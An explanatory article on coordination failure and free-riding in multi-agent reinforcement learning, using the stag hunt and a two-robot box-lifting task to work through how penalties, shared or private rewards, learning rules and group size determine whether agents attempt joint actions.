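# Coordination failure and free-riding when failed joint actions are penalised

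## Joint tasks, payoffs and learning agents

Some tasks bring a reward only if several agents act at the same moment. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a program, an animal or a person. A joint action is the combination of what all the agents do at one moment. The usual example is a pair of robots facing a box that neither can lift alone. If both lift, they earn a reward. If only one lifts, the box doesn't move, the lifter wastes energy, and the designer of the task imposes a penalty. If neither lifts, there is no reward or penalty. Predators that can only bring down their prey together face much the same choice.

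Two robots that learn from experience often fail to learn to lift together, even though both gain from lifting. In *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to lift cargo that needed at least two of them, and raised the penalty for a failed lift from 0 to 0.3. As the penalty grew, the four existing methods they tested tended to produce agents that never lifted. Those agents had settled on what Liu and colleagues call a lazy action, such as staying still, which cannot contribute to the lift and so avoids the penalty for trying alone. Their own method solved the task at every penalty level, so the task was learnable.

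### The stag hunt

Game theorists knew of this situation long before researchers began training robots. In 1755 Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a party of hunters after a deer. Each had to stay at his post for the hunt to succeed, but would leave to chase a hare if one ran past. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) assigned payoffs to a two-person version. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a stag hunted together is worth 4 to each, and hunting stag alone brings nothing.

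| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A table like this is a payoff matrix. Each cell lists your payoff and then your partner's.

A best response is the action that pays you most, given what your partner does. If your partner hunts stag, your best response is stag (4 against 3). If your partner hunts hare, it is hare (3 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so that nobody can gain by switching alone. Write R₁ and R₂ for the two players' rewards. Then the pair of actions (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if

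R₁(a, b) ≥ R₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′, and R₂(a, b) ≥ R₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′.

The table has two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The mixed cells are not equilibria, since the lone stag hunter would rather have hunted hare and the hare hunter would rather have joined the stag hunt. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) sets aside a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise, because the slightest change of belief moves the players away from it. If agents keep adjusting their behaviour towards whatever earns the highest payoff, and eventually stop adjusting, they can stop at an equilibrium, but not necessarily the good one. A coordination failure occurs when a group settles at an equilibrium that is worse for every member than another it could have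 reached.

Hunting hare can still be sensible. Skyrms points out that a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects a payoff of 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice only if the player is more than three-quarters sure that the partner will hunt stag. Game theorists call the hare outcome risk-dominant, meaning roughly that it is the safer choice when a player can't tell what the other will do.

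In Skyrms's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. A player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does best by cooperating too. The players' interests don't conflict, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. Rousseau's own hunter fits this description rather badly. In the passage that the John Templeton Foundation quotes, he catches his hare and cares "very little" that his companions have lost their prey, whereas the hunter in the game may want the stag very much and still chase the hare because he doubts that the others will cooperate.

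The box task is a stag hunt with 3 subtracted from every payoff in the table, which leaves every comparison between actions unchanged. Hunting stag together now gives each hunter 1, hunting stag alone gives −3, and hunting hare gives 0. The two robots face the same payoffs, with lifting in place of hunting stag and staying still in place of hunting hare. Each robot receives 1 if both lift, and a robot that lifts alone receives a penalty of 3.

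Learning agents can end up in either equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents moved around a nine-by-nine grid, collected resources and then met to play a stag hunt. The experimenters varied how risk-averse the agents were. The less averse pairs settled on the stag, with a team return near 60, and the most averse settled on the hare, with a return near 20. But when the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs.

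### Shared and individual rewards

In some joint tasks each agent has its own reward, like Rousseau's hunter who keeps the hare he catches, so one agent can do well while another does badly. *Two Body Problem* (2019) describes a simulated task of this kind, in which two agents have to find a piece of furniture in a room and lift it together. Both have to perform the pickup at the same moment, with the object in view and less than 1.5 metres away. Each agent receives 1 for a successful joint pickup, and loses 0.1 for a failed pickup of its own and 0.02 for other failed actions such as walking into a wall.

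In many engineered teams, every member instead receives the same reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cooperative case this way. Designers often share the reward for practical reasons. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that it can be hard to define a sensible reward for each agent and trivial to define one for the whole team. For example, it is easy to check whether a team of robots has lifted a box, but working out how much credit each robot deserves is a research problem of its own.

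The choice between individual and shared rewards determines which robots are penalised for a failure. With individual rewards, a robot that stays still gets 0 whatever its partner does, and a robot that lifts alone takes the whole penalty. With a shared reward, both robots are penalised for a lone attempt, so staying still is safe only if the partner also stays still. Agents that share a reward also can't gain at each other's expense, so selfishness can't explain why one stays idle when its help would have raised the team's total.

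What triggers the penalty also matters. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained teams of robots, including a pair of physical ones, with a shared reward that subtracts 1 at every time step and another 100 at the end if the task has failed. A team that never tries loses the same 100 as a team that tries and drops the load. Doing nothing therefore does not avoid the penalty, whereas in the box task it does, because only attempts are penalised.

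Shared rewards can also encourage free-riding. Suppose three robots are enough to lift a heavier box and a fourth stands by. All four receive the reward, so the fourth robot's learning rule reinforces standing by. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to a common reward is called the credit assignment problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the same effect in teams that receive one reward for a final answer: training updates every agent as if all had contributed equally, even when one did most of the work.

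Individual rewards avoid that problem, but agents may settle on behaviour that suits each of them and is poor for the group. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, ran one learning method with both kinds of reward on two versions of a foraging game. Agents with a shared reward learned to cooperate in both versions. But a shared reward gets noisier as the number of agents grows, because each agent's feedback includes the effects of everything its teammates did. Individual rewards can make learning faster, especially in large teams. Neither kind of reward is better in every case, a trade-off Le and Ta call a "reward dilemma".

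### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought more. Many methods do this by keeping an action value for each action, written Q(a), which is a running estimate of the reward that the action brings. For a task that consists of a single decision, Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, use the simplest form of the rule known as Q-learning. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent sets

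Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a)),

where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, fixes how far one new experience moves the old estimate.

Suppose the box carries a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3 for the lone lifter, α is 0.1, and the value of lifting starts at 0. One lone attempt lowers that value to −0.3, and a success on the next attempt raises it only to −0.17. The value of staying still remains 0, so after one failure and one success, a robot that chooses the action with the higher estimated value stays still.

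Tasks with many steps need a longer rule, because an action can pay off later. Amato gives the standard one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. A second family of methods, called policy gradient, adjusts the action probabilities directly to raise the expected reward, instead of choosing actions by value.

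An agent that always took the action with the highest current value would never find out whether it was wrong about the other actions, so learners explore. A common method is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Claus and Boutilier mostly use a smoother method, Boltzmann exploration, which makes higher-valued actions more likely. A "temperature" setting, lowered over time, controls how much more likely they are.

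Exploration is worthwhile for a single learner, even though it loses some reward. In a joint task, however, one robot's exploration can make the other robot's lift fail. While both choose at random between lifting and staying still, a robot that lifts finds its partner lifting only half the time, so its average reward is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. Staying still looks better, even though lifting together is the best outcome. This is a case of relative overgeneralisation, in which learners prefer an inferior action because it does better on average against partners who are still exploring. Random exploration is even less likely to produce a joint lift with realistic action sets because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an agent usually has only a few actions that help with the lift and many, such as moving about or standing still, that don't.

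The robot in this example is an independent learner. It learns the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. A large part of this approach's appeal is that it can use any method designed for a single agent. However, the partner is learning too. Amato stresses that an independent learner's rewards depend on what the other agents were doing during training, and that those agents keep changing, so the values it is trying to estimate also change and may never settle.

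A joint-action learner keeps a separate value for every combination of actions and predicts its partner's next move from how often the partner has taken each action. Claus and Boutilier tested how much this helps. In their simplest game, two agents each have two actions and share a reward of 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Both independent and joint-action learners came to coordinate, and over 100 trials the joint-action learners did only somewhat better. The difference was small because a joint-action learner, even if it knows the reward for each combination, has to average over what it expects its partner to do when choosing its own action. This gives it roughly the same value that an independent learner gets from experience. In the box task, a joint-action learner that has seen its partner lift half the time also calculates a value of −1 for lifting, so it also stays still.

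A single controller can choose for everyone in a small team, but the number of joint actions multiplies with every robot added. Four robots with five actions each already have 5⁴ = 625. A controller also needs fast and reliable communication while the team is at work. The most common arrangement, according to Amato, is central training with separate execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm has access to what every agent observes and does. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. Value decomposition, which Liu and colleagues set out to repair, is a method of this kind. It trains a value for the whole team, built from one value function per agent, and each agent keeps its own function. Amato warns that central training is more popular than its merits justify and sometimes does no better than letting agents learn separately. In the box example, a robot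 trained centrally must still decide whether to lift without seeing what its partner is about to do.

### Three explanations of inaction

Researchers have offered three explanations for why a robot stands idle beside a box, and its behaviour looks the same under each. In one, the agent would gain by lifting if its partner lifted too, but the chance of that is too low to justify the risk of trying alone. Liu and colleagues describe such agents as "fearing other agents not cooperating", where the fear is simply a low value that the agent has learned for lifting.

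A free-riding agent abstains because it expects the others to succeed without it. A more reliable partner therefore makes it less inclined to help, but would reassure a fearful agent.

Poor credit assignment can lead agents to free-ride even if they have no expectations about their partner. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that agents may turn lazy because they cannot tell whether they caused the team's reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a related problem, in which one agent learns something useful first and training then discourages the other from exploring, because doing so would worsen the first agent's results. According to *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), some agents in teams of large language models also contribute little and rely on the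 rest.

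## When attempting a joint action is worth the risk

A robot beside the box has to decide whether the chance of a joint lift is worth the risk of a penalty. That depends on how often its partner lifts, how large the reward is compared with the penalty, and which robots are penalised when a lift fails.

### A penalty shared by the team

Liu and colleagues reduce the lifting task to a choice between lifting and being lazy. R is the reward for a joint lift, and P is the penalty when too few agents lift.

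| | Partner lifts | Partner is lazy |
|---|---|---|
| **You lift** | +R | −P |
| **You are lazy** | −P | 0 |

Each cell contains a single number because both agents receive the same reward. Liu and colleagues describe a punishment for the agent that lifts alone, but their matrix applies P to both agents, so an agent that doesn't lift loses as much as the partner that does.

Let p be the probability that the partner is lazy. An agent that lifts gains R with probability 1 − p and loses P with probability p, so on average it receives

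(1 − p)R − pP.

A lazy agent loses P whenever its partner lifts and gets 0 otherwise, an average of

−(1 − p)P.

Lifting is the better choice if

(1 − p)R − pP > −(1 − p)P.

Moving the penalties to the right-hand side gives

(1 − p)R > pP − (1 − p)P = (2p − 1)P,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)P gives the threshold:

R/P > (2p − 1)/(1 − p).

The team is penalised when exactly one agent lifts, which happens with probability p if an agent lifts and 1 − p if it is lazy. So if the partner lifts more than half the time, being lazy brings the penalty more often than lifting does. The right-hand side of the threshold is then negative, and any reward is enough. In *UneVEn*, Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) derived the same threshold, with an extra term for future rewards, for two predators standing next to their prey. They point out that no penalty, however large, will deter an agent whose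 partner attempts the capture more than half the time.

A shared penalty therefore can't make staying still the better choice for two robots that each lift half the time. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, lifting averaged −1 and staying still brought 0. If the robots had shared the penalty, staying still would have averaged −1.5. A shared penalty deters lifting only if the partner fails to lift more than half the time, as a partner choosing at random among many actions usually does.

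*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three actions. The reward is 3 if both agents choose action A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. An agent does better by choosing A only if its partner chooses A more than two-fifths of the time. A partner that picks among the three actions at random chooses A only a third of the time, so both agents come to prefer the other actions.

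### A penalty for the lone lifter only

Now suppose that only the agent that lifts alone pays. Lifting still averages (1 − p)R − pP, but a lazy agent gets 0 whatever its partner does. Lifting is better if (1 − p)R − pP > 0, or

R/P > p/(1 − p).

This threshold is always exactly 1 higher than the shared one, because the difference between them is (1 − p)/(1 − p).

| Partner's chance of being lazy | R/P must exceed (shared penalty) | R/P must exceed (private penalty) |
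|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5/6 | 4 | 5 |
| 9/10 | 8 | 9 |

Sharing the penalty makes lifting more attractive because it makes laziness worse, though lifting is no safer than before. An agent can no longer escape the penalty by staying out, and if its partner lifts, joining in saves them both from a loss.

Whether the penalty falls on one agent or both matters a lot when the partner is fairly reliable, but little when it rarely lifts. In the game that Zhu and colleagues describe, a private penalty would raise the required chance of the partner choosing A from two-fifths to two-thirds. Like Liu and colleagues, they say that the penalty falls on the agent that acted alone, but their figure of two-fifths is correct only if both agents are penalised.

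### A worked example

Suppose two robots are still choosing at random among six actions, one of which is lifting. Each robot's partner then does not lift with probability 5/6. The reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.3, as in the harshest version of the lifting task that Liu and colleagues used.

With a shared penalty, lifting averages

(1/6 × 1) − (5/6 × 0.3) = −0.083,

while laziness averages

−(1/6 × 0.3) = −0.05.

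A robot loses on average with either choice, but it loses less by being lazy. The table gives a required reward-to-penalty ratio of 4 for a shared penalty and 5 for a private one, so with a reward of 1 the break-even penalties are 0.25 and 0.20. Between those penalties, the better choice depends entirely on whether the penalty is shared or private. At a penalty of 0.22, for instance, lifting averages −0.017 under either rule. Laziness yields 0 if the penalty is private, so it is the better choice, but it averages −0.037 if the robots share the penalty, so lifting is better.

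Some published tasks set the penalty well above the break-even point. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses a foraging game in which two agents must collect a food item at the same moment. Success brings a reward of 1, and a failed attempt brings every agent a penalty of 0.6. An agent can move in four directions or try to forage, so a partner choosing at random tries to forage a fifth of the time. If both agents are already beside the food, the break-even penalty is 1/3, and the actual penalty is almost twice that. In the two-agent game, only Christianos and colleagues' own two methods scored well above zero, which they attribute to the large penalty.

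### Lifts that need more agents

The risk grows quickly with the number of agents that a lift requires. Suppose that three robots must all lift, each again choosing at random among six actions, and that every robot taking part in a failed lift pays P itself. The other two both lift with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Lifting therefore averages

R/36 − 35P/36,

and laziness brings 0, so R/P must exceed 35. With a reward of 1, the penalty has to stay below about 0.029, compared with 0.20 when two robots were enough. If n robots must all lift and each has m equally likely actions, the ratio has to exceed mⁿ⁻¹ − 1. For a fourth robot, that means 215.

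Sharing the penalty helps here too. A lazy robot is then penalised whenever at least one of the other two lifts, which happens with probability 11/36. Lifting is better if R − 35P > −11P, so R/P must exceed 24.

These figures depend on the partners choosing independently. If the other two always made the same choice, perhaps because they followed the same signal, they would both lift a sixth of the time. The private threshold would then fall from 35 back to 5.

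In their own three-agent lifting task, Liu and colleagues set the reward at 2 and the penalty at 0.005. The reward is therefore 400 times the penalty, compared with 3.3 times in the harshest version of the task that needs only two agents.

Even a ratio well above 24 may be too low in practice. Gupta and colleagues tested a predator-prey task in which three agents, each with six actions, had to capture a prey together, and a failed attempt penalised the whole team. VDN, a value decomposition method that adds up one value per agent, stopped solving the task at a penalty between 0.004 and 0.008 times the reward, whereas the calculation above would allow up to 0.042. Their task was harder in several ways. A predator could attempt a capture with no other predator nearby, when it had no chance of success, and the hunt continued after each attempt, so the agents' estimates of later rewards also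 affected their choices. The simple threshold shows whether each factor raises or lowers the penalty that agents will tolerate, but it can greatly overestimate the size of that penalty.

### The critical probability

Game theorists usually ask how likely the partner must be to take part, rather than how large the reward must be. An attempt has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when the partner's chance of lifting, 1 − p in the notation above, exceeds the critical probability, p*.

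Call that chance q. In a stag hunt, an attempt pays better on average if

q × (joint payoff) + (1 − q) × (lone payoff) > safe payoff.

Solving for q gives

p* = (safe payoff − lone payoff) / (joint payoff − lone payoff).

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) calculate the threshold p* for several games in *The Price of Paranoia*. In one, hunting together brings 5, playing safe brings 2 and hunting alone brings −5, so p* = 7/10. In another, the corresponding payoffs are 3, 1 and 0, so p* = 1/3. An agent that expects its partner to take part half the time should play safe in the first game and attempt the joint action in the second.

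The formula can also be used to compare remedies. In the harsher game, doubling the joint payoff from 5 to 10 would lower p* from 0.70 to 0.47, while raising the lone payoff from −5 to 0 would lower it to 0.40.

When p* is above one-half, the safe outcome is risk-dominant, because playing safe is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this condition.

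#### If the safe payoff varies

The formula holds only if the safe action gives the same reward whatever the partner does, which isn't the case in the stag hunt that Christianos and colleagues use. Two agents that both take the risky action get 4 each, and an agent that takes it alone gets 0. The safe action gives 3 if the partner takes the risky action and 2 if the partner also plays safe. Against a partner choosing at random, the risky action gives 2 on average and the safe action gives 2.5.

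Games like this need a formula with all four payoffs. Write J for the joint payoff and L for the lone payoff, S₁ for the payoff from abstaining when the partner makes the attempt, and S₀ for the payoff when both abstain. The condition that Peysakhovich and Lerer give for hunting then leads to

p* = (S₀ − L) / [(J − S₁) + (S₀ − L)].

For the game with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, the threshold p* is 2/3. The same formula applies to both versions of the lifting task. With a private penalty, p* = P/(R + P), which approaches 1 as the penalty grows. With a shared penalty, an agent that abstains also loses P if its partner lifts, so p* = P/(R + 2P), which stays below one-half however large the penalty is.

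#### If the agent has to estimate its partner's behaviour

An agent that knew q could compare it with p*, but a learning agent has to infer from experience whether attempts are worthwhile, and near the threshold that experience is unreliable. In the game with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, suppose that the partner hunts 75% of the time. Hunting then averages 2.5, which is 0.5 better than playing safe, but each hunt yields either 5 or −5, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The agent would need about 75 hunts to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.5. A few early failures could easily convince it that hunting was worse.

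The formula also assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the threshold is higher for an agent that is averse to variable payoffs.

#### If the attempt affects later rewards

The formula covers a single decision with no later rounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer also leave out strategies that depend on earlier rounds, arguing that these can't create a better equilibrium in a stag hunt, where the best outcome is already an equilibrium in a single round. But their argument is about which outcomes are stable. A lone attempt that looks not worth the risk in one round might still be worthwhile if it made the partner more likely to join in later.

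Later rewards can also be a reason to wait. In the simplified game that Gupta and colleagues analyse, any attempt at a capture ends the episode, whether it succeeds or fails. Predators that both hold back keep the chance of a later reward. If V is the discounted value of that chance, attempting the capture is better only if

R > P(1/q − 2) + V(1/q − 1).

At the start of training, the agents expect no future reward, so V is near 0. If they choose among three actions at random, q is 1/3 and the condition becomes R > P + 2V. When V is half of R, an attempt is no better than waiting, even without a penalty.

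In Boulder Push, another task from Christianos and colleagues, later rewards favour an attempt instead. Two agents have to push a boulder to the edge of a grid. Each joint push earns 0.1, and an agent that tries to push alone is penalised 0.1. Each agent has four possible moves, so with a random partner the ratio of reward to penalty would have to exceed 2 for the immediate reward to justify an attempt, even if the agents shared the penalty. The ratio is only 1. But each successful push moves the boulder closer to the edge, and finishing the task earns a further 1, so the immediate 0.1 understates the value of pushing.

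### What counts as a penalty

An attempt can be risky even if a designer imposes no fine. In the stag hunt described in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, an article on the evolution of cooperation, someone who hunts stag alone loses only the hare they could have caught, a small but certain meal. If the safe payoff is fixed, the penalty P is the safe payoff minus the payoff for attempting alone, and the reward R is the joint payoff minus the safe payoff. For Skyrms's hunter, P is 3 and R is 1, as in the box task.

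Wasted energy works a little differently, because an agent spends energy even when the lift succeeds. *Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game* (Cuaresma, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) analyses a game in which everyone who lifts pays a cost c, everyone receives a benefit b if the lift succeeds, and failure carries no separate penalty. If two agents are both necessary and together always succeed, p* is c/b. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.3, p* is 0.30. If the cost is replaced by a private fine of 0.3, charged only on failure, p* is 0.23.

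Lost time deters an agent only if a failed attempt wastes more time than the safe option. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained predators that earned 100 for a capture and lost 5 at every time step. They lost the 5 whether they chased or waited, so this penalty alone gave them no reason to avoid chasing. In some versions, moving also used up stamina, which predators regained by standing still, so a failed chase could leave a predator unable to move when the next chance came. A single predator could catch prey in this task, so there was no penalty for acting alone. If a capture required two predators, lost stamina would be part of the penalty for chasing alone.

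Removing a penalty can make learning harder, even though it lowers p*. *GridToPix* (2021) trained pairs of simulated agents to move furniture together, normally with a penalty for failed actions. Training became less efficient without the penalty. The paper attributes this to how closely the two agents depend on each other, which makes feedback about failed coordination essential. Without a penalty, an agent may get the same reward of 0 for a failed attempt as for doing nothing, and so learn little from the failure.

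## Why groups settle on the safe outcome

Comparing a partner's chance of taking part with the critical probability, p*, treats the partner's behaviour as given, even though the partner is making the same comparison. Both lift if each expects the other to, and neither lifts if neither expects it, so either outcome confirms what they expected.

A coordination failure is an equilibrium that is worse than another the group could have reached. One robot lifting while the other stands still is not an equilibrium, and the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* calls this miscoordination. Agents that respond to their payoffs tend to move out of miscoordination, but in a coordination failure no agent has a reason to change its action unless others change theirs too.

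Two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would also both gain from cooperating, but mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium there. Suppose an outsider made both players cooperate for one round and then left. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, each could then raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting, so cooperation would break down. In the stag hunt, a hunter who went back to hares would drop from 4 to 3, so both would keep hunting stag. A group may therefore need to switch together only once to escape a coordination failure, with no lasting change to its rewards.

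### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than the others. Risk dominance depends on how much each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. With two players and two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the players' losses is larger. In a symmetric game with two actions, this gives the same answer as checking whether p* is above one-half.

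*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives two example games that differ only in L, the payoff for a lone attempt.

| | Partner attempts | Partner abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **You attempt** | 1, 1 | L, −1 |
| **You abstain** | −1, L | 0, 0 |

In the first game L is −1, so it is the lifting task with a shared penalty and R = P = 1. An agent that deviates alone from the joint outcome loses 2, and one that deviates alone from the safe outcome loses 1. The products of the two agents' losses are 4 and 1, so the joint outcome is risk-dominant, and p* is 1/3. In the second game L is −100. Deviating from the joint outcome still loses 2, but deviating from the safe one now loses 100. The products are 4 and 10,000, so the safe outcome is risk-dominant, and p* is 0.98. Both games have the same two equilibria, and the joint outcome is better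 by the same amount in each. The risk-dominant outcome changes when L falls below −2.

The products are most useful when the agents face different risks. Suppose two robots each earn 1 for a joint lift, but one loses 3 if it lifts alone and the other loses 0.2. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for the joint outcome and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the safe one, so lifting together is risk-dominant. The first robot needs at least a 3/4 probability that its partner will lift to justify lifting, while the second needs only 1/6.

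Payoff dominance and risk dominance often conflict. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, notes that Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. In 1995, Harsanyi adopted risk dominance instead.

### Basins of attraction

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which players who keep adjusting reach it. Suppose members of a large population pair off at random each round and drift towards whichever action has the higher payoff. If the share attempting the joint action is above p*, attempting has the higher payoff and the share grows until everyone attempts. If it is below p*, it shrinks to zero. The joint outcome's basin therefore has width 1 − p*, and the risk-dominant outcome is the one with the wider basin. In Skyrms's stag hunt, where p* is 3/4, the population ends up hunting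 stag only if more than three-quarters of it starts out doing so.

The range of starting points that lead to cooperation can shrink to almost nothing when success depends on everyone. In Crawford's simplified stag hunt, each player chooses an effort of 1 or 2 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Each player gets 2 if everyone chooses 2, and 1 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 2 while someone else chooses 1 gets nothing. When the players meet in pairs, high effort spreads if more than half of them start with it. When the whole population plays as a single group, one player's low effort cuts everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0, so the others do better to lower their effort too. High effort by everyone is still an equilibrium, but the population reaches it only if every player starts with high effort.

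The larger the group, the more likely each member must be to take part. If all n members are needed, and each of the others takes part independently with probability q, an attempt is worthwhile only if qⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all the others take part, is above p*. With a p* of one-half, q must be above 50% in a pair, 79% in a group of four and 95% in a group of fifteen.

### Rare mistakes and the long run

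A population that always adjusts towards the better action stays at whichever equilibrium it reaches first. *Learning, Mutation, and Long-run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) study what happens if its members occasionally make mistakes. Enough mistakes at once can move the population out of either equilibrium. In games like the stag hunt, as mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant outcome, which game theorists therefore call stochastically stable.

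Groups settle on the safe outcome because it takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave it than to fall back into it. Suppose ten robots pair off at random to lift boxes, with a reward of 1 and a private penalty of 3, so that p* is 3/4. Each robot chooses the best reply to what the other nine did in the previous round, but with a small probability ε it does the opposite. If all ten are lifting, three mistakes in the same round are enough to make the group stop, because each remaining lifter then sees only six of the other nine lifting. If all ten are standing still, eight must lift by mistake in the same round to get the group lifting. With ε at 1%, the three mistakes happen together about once in 9,000 rounds and the eight about once in 200 trillion. Cutting ε to 0.1% makes the eight mistakes another 100,000 times rarer relative to the three.

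The process can be very slow. With 100 robots, 25 must stop lifting by mistake in the same round, which happens roughly once in 10²⁷ rounds at an error rate of 1%. A large population that begins by lifting will therefore keep lifting for any practical length of time, even though lifting is not the stochastically stable outcome.

Convergence can be far faster when each member of a group interacts only with its neighbours, as Ellison (1993) proved in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*. If the same 100 robots stand in a ring and each lifts only with its two neighbours, a robot with one idle neighbour expects a partner to lift only half the time. That is below p*, so it stops. If two adjacent robots stop by mistake, each keeps the other idle, and idleness spreads by one robot in each direction every round. With ε at 1%, such a pair appears about once in 100 rounds.

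The result also depends on mistakes being equally likely whatever the group is doing. Suppose the ten robots experiment less when things are going well, and make a mistake once in 1,000 choices while everyone is lifting but once in 10 while everyone is idle. Three mistakes among the lifters are then less likely than eight among the idle robots, so the group spends more time lifting. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that suitable differences in error rates can make either equilibrium the long-run outcome.

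Frequent mistakes can make the joint outcome collapse without any unlucky coincidence. If every robot did the opposite of what it intended 30% of the time, a lifter's partner would lift only 70% of the time even when everyone intended to lift, and 70% is below p*.

The way agents learn can also change the outcome. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) shows that populations can settle on the payoff-dominant outcome if their members copy whoever is doing best. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) covers reinforcement learners that keep a slow-moving average of their own rewards. Each reward makes an agent more likely to repeat the action, in proportion to the reward's size, but the increase is smaller if the reward fell below that average.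 Chasparis derived conditions under which these agents converge to the efficient equilibrium without observing each other's actions. The proofs require all rewards to be positive, so a task with penalties would first need its payoffs shifted upwards.

### Whether a promise helps

If doubt is the only obstacle, agents might remove it by announcing what they will do. Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, argued that such an announcement may carry no information. In Aumann's example, two players who both take the risky action get 9 each, and a player who takes it alone gets 0. A player who plays safe gets 8 if the partner takes the risk and 7 if the partner also plays safe. A player who plans to play safe therefore still wants the partner to take the risk, because that brings 8 instead of 7. Players would promise to take the risk whether or not they intended to, so a partner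 can't infer their intention from the promise.

One reply is that a player who expects to be believed has a good reason to keep the promise, since cooperating then brings 9 and playing safe only 8. Aumann's argument is strongest for a player who has already decided to play safe. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this by varying whether people sent messages before or after choosing an action. Messages increased cooperation much more when people sent them first. The effect of messages also depends on the payoffs. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that messages helped less in a game with Aumann's structure than in one where a player who played safe gained nothing from the partner's attempt to cooperate.

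Aumann's argument applies when a player who plays safe earns more if the partner takes the risk, as in the stag hunt that Christianos and colleagues use. Many joint tasks don't have this structure. In Skyrms's game, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so gains nothing by misleading anyone. If a team shares its penalties, a robot that is going to stay still is worse off if its partner lifts, so it does better when the partner knows it will stay still.

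### Group size in the minimum-effort game

The best-known experiments on coordination failure come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to each other. Each student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 for every unit of their own. After each round they usually learned only what the lowest effort had been. Some of the payoffs, in dollars, were:

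| Your effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the best equilibrium pays almost twice as much as the worst. According to Crawford, the students' first choices varied widely, but their choices then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing an effort of 1.

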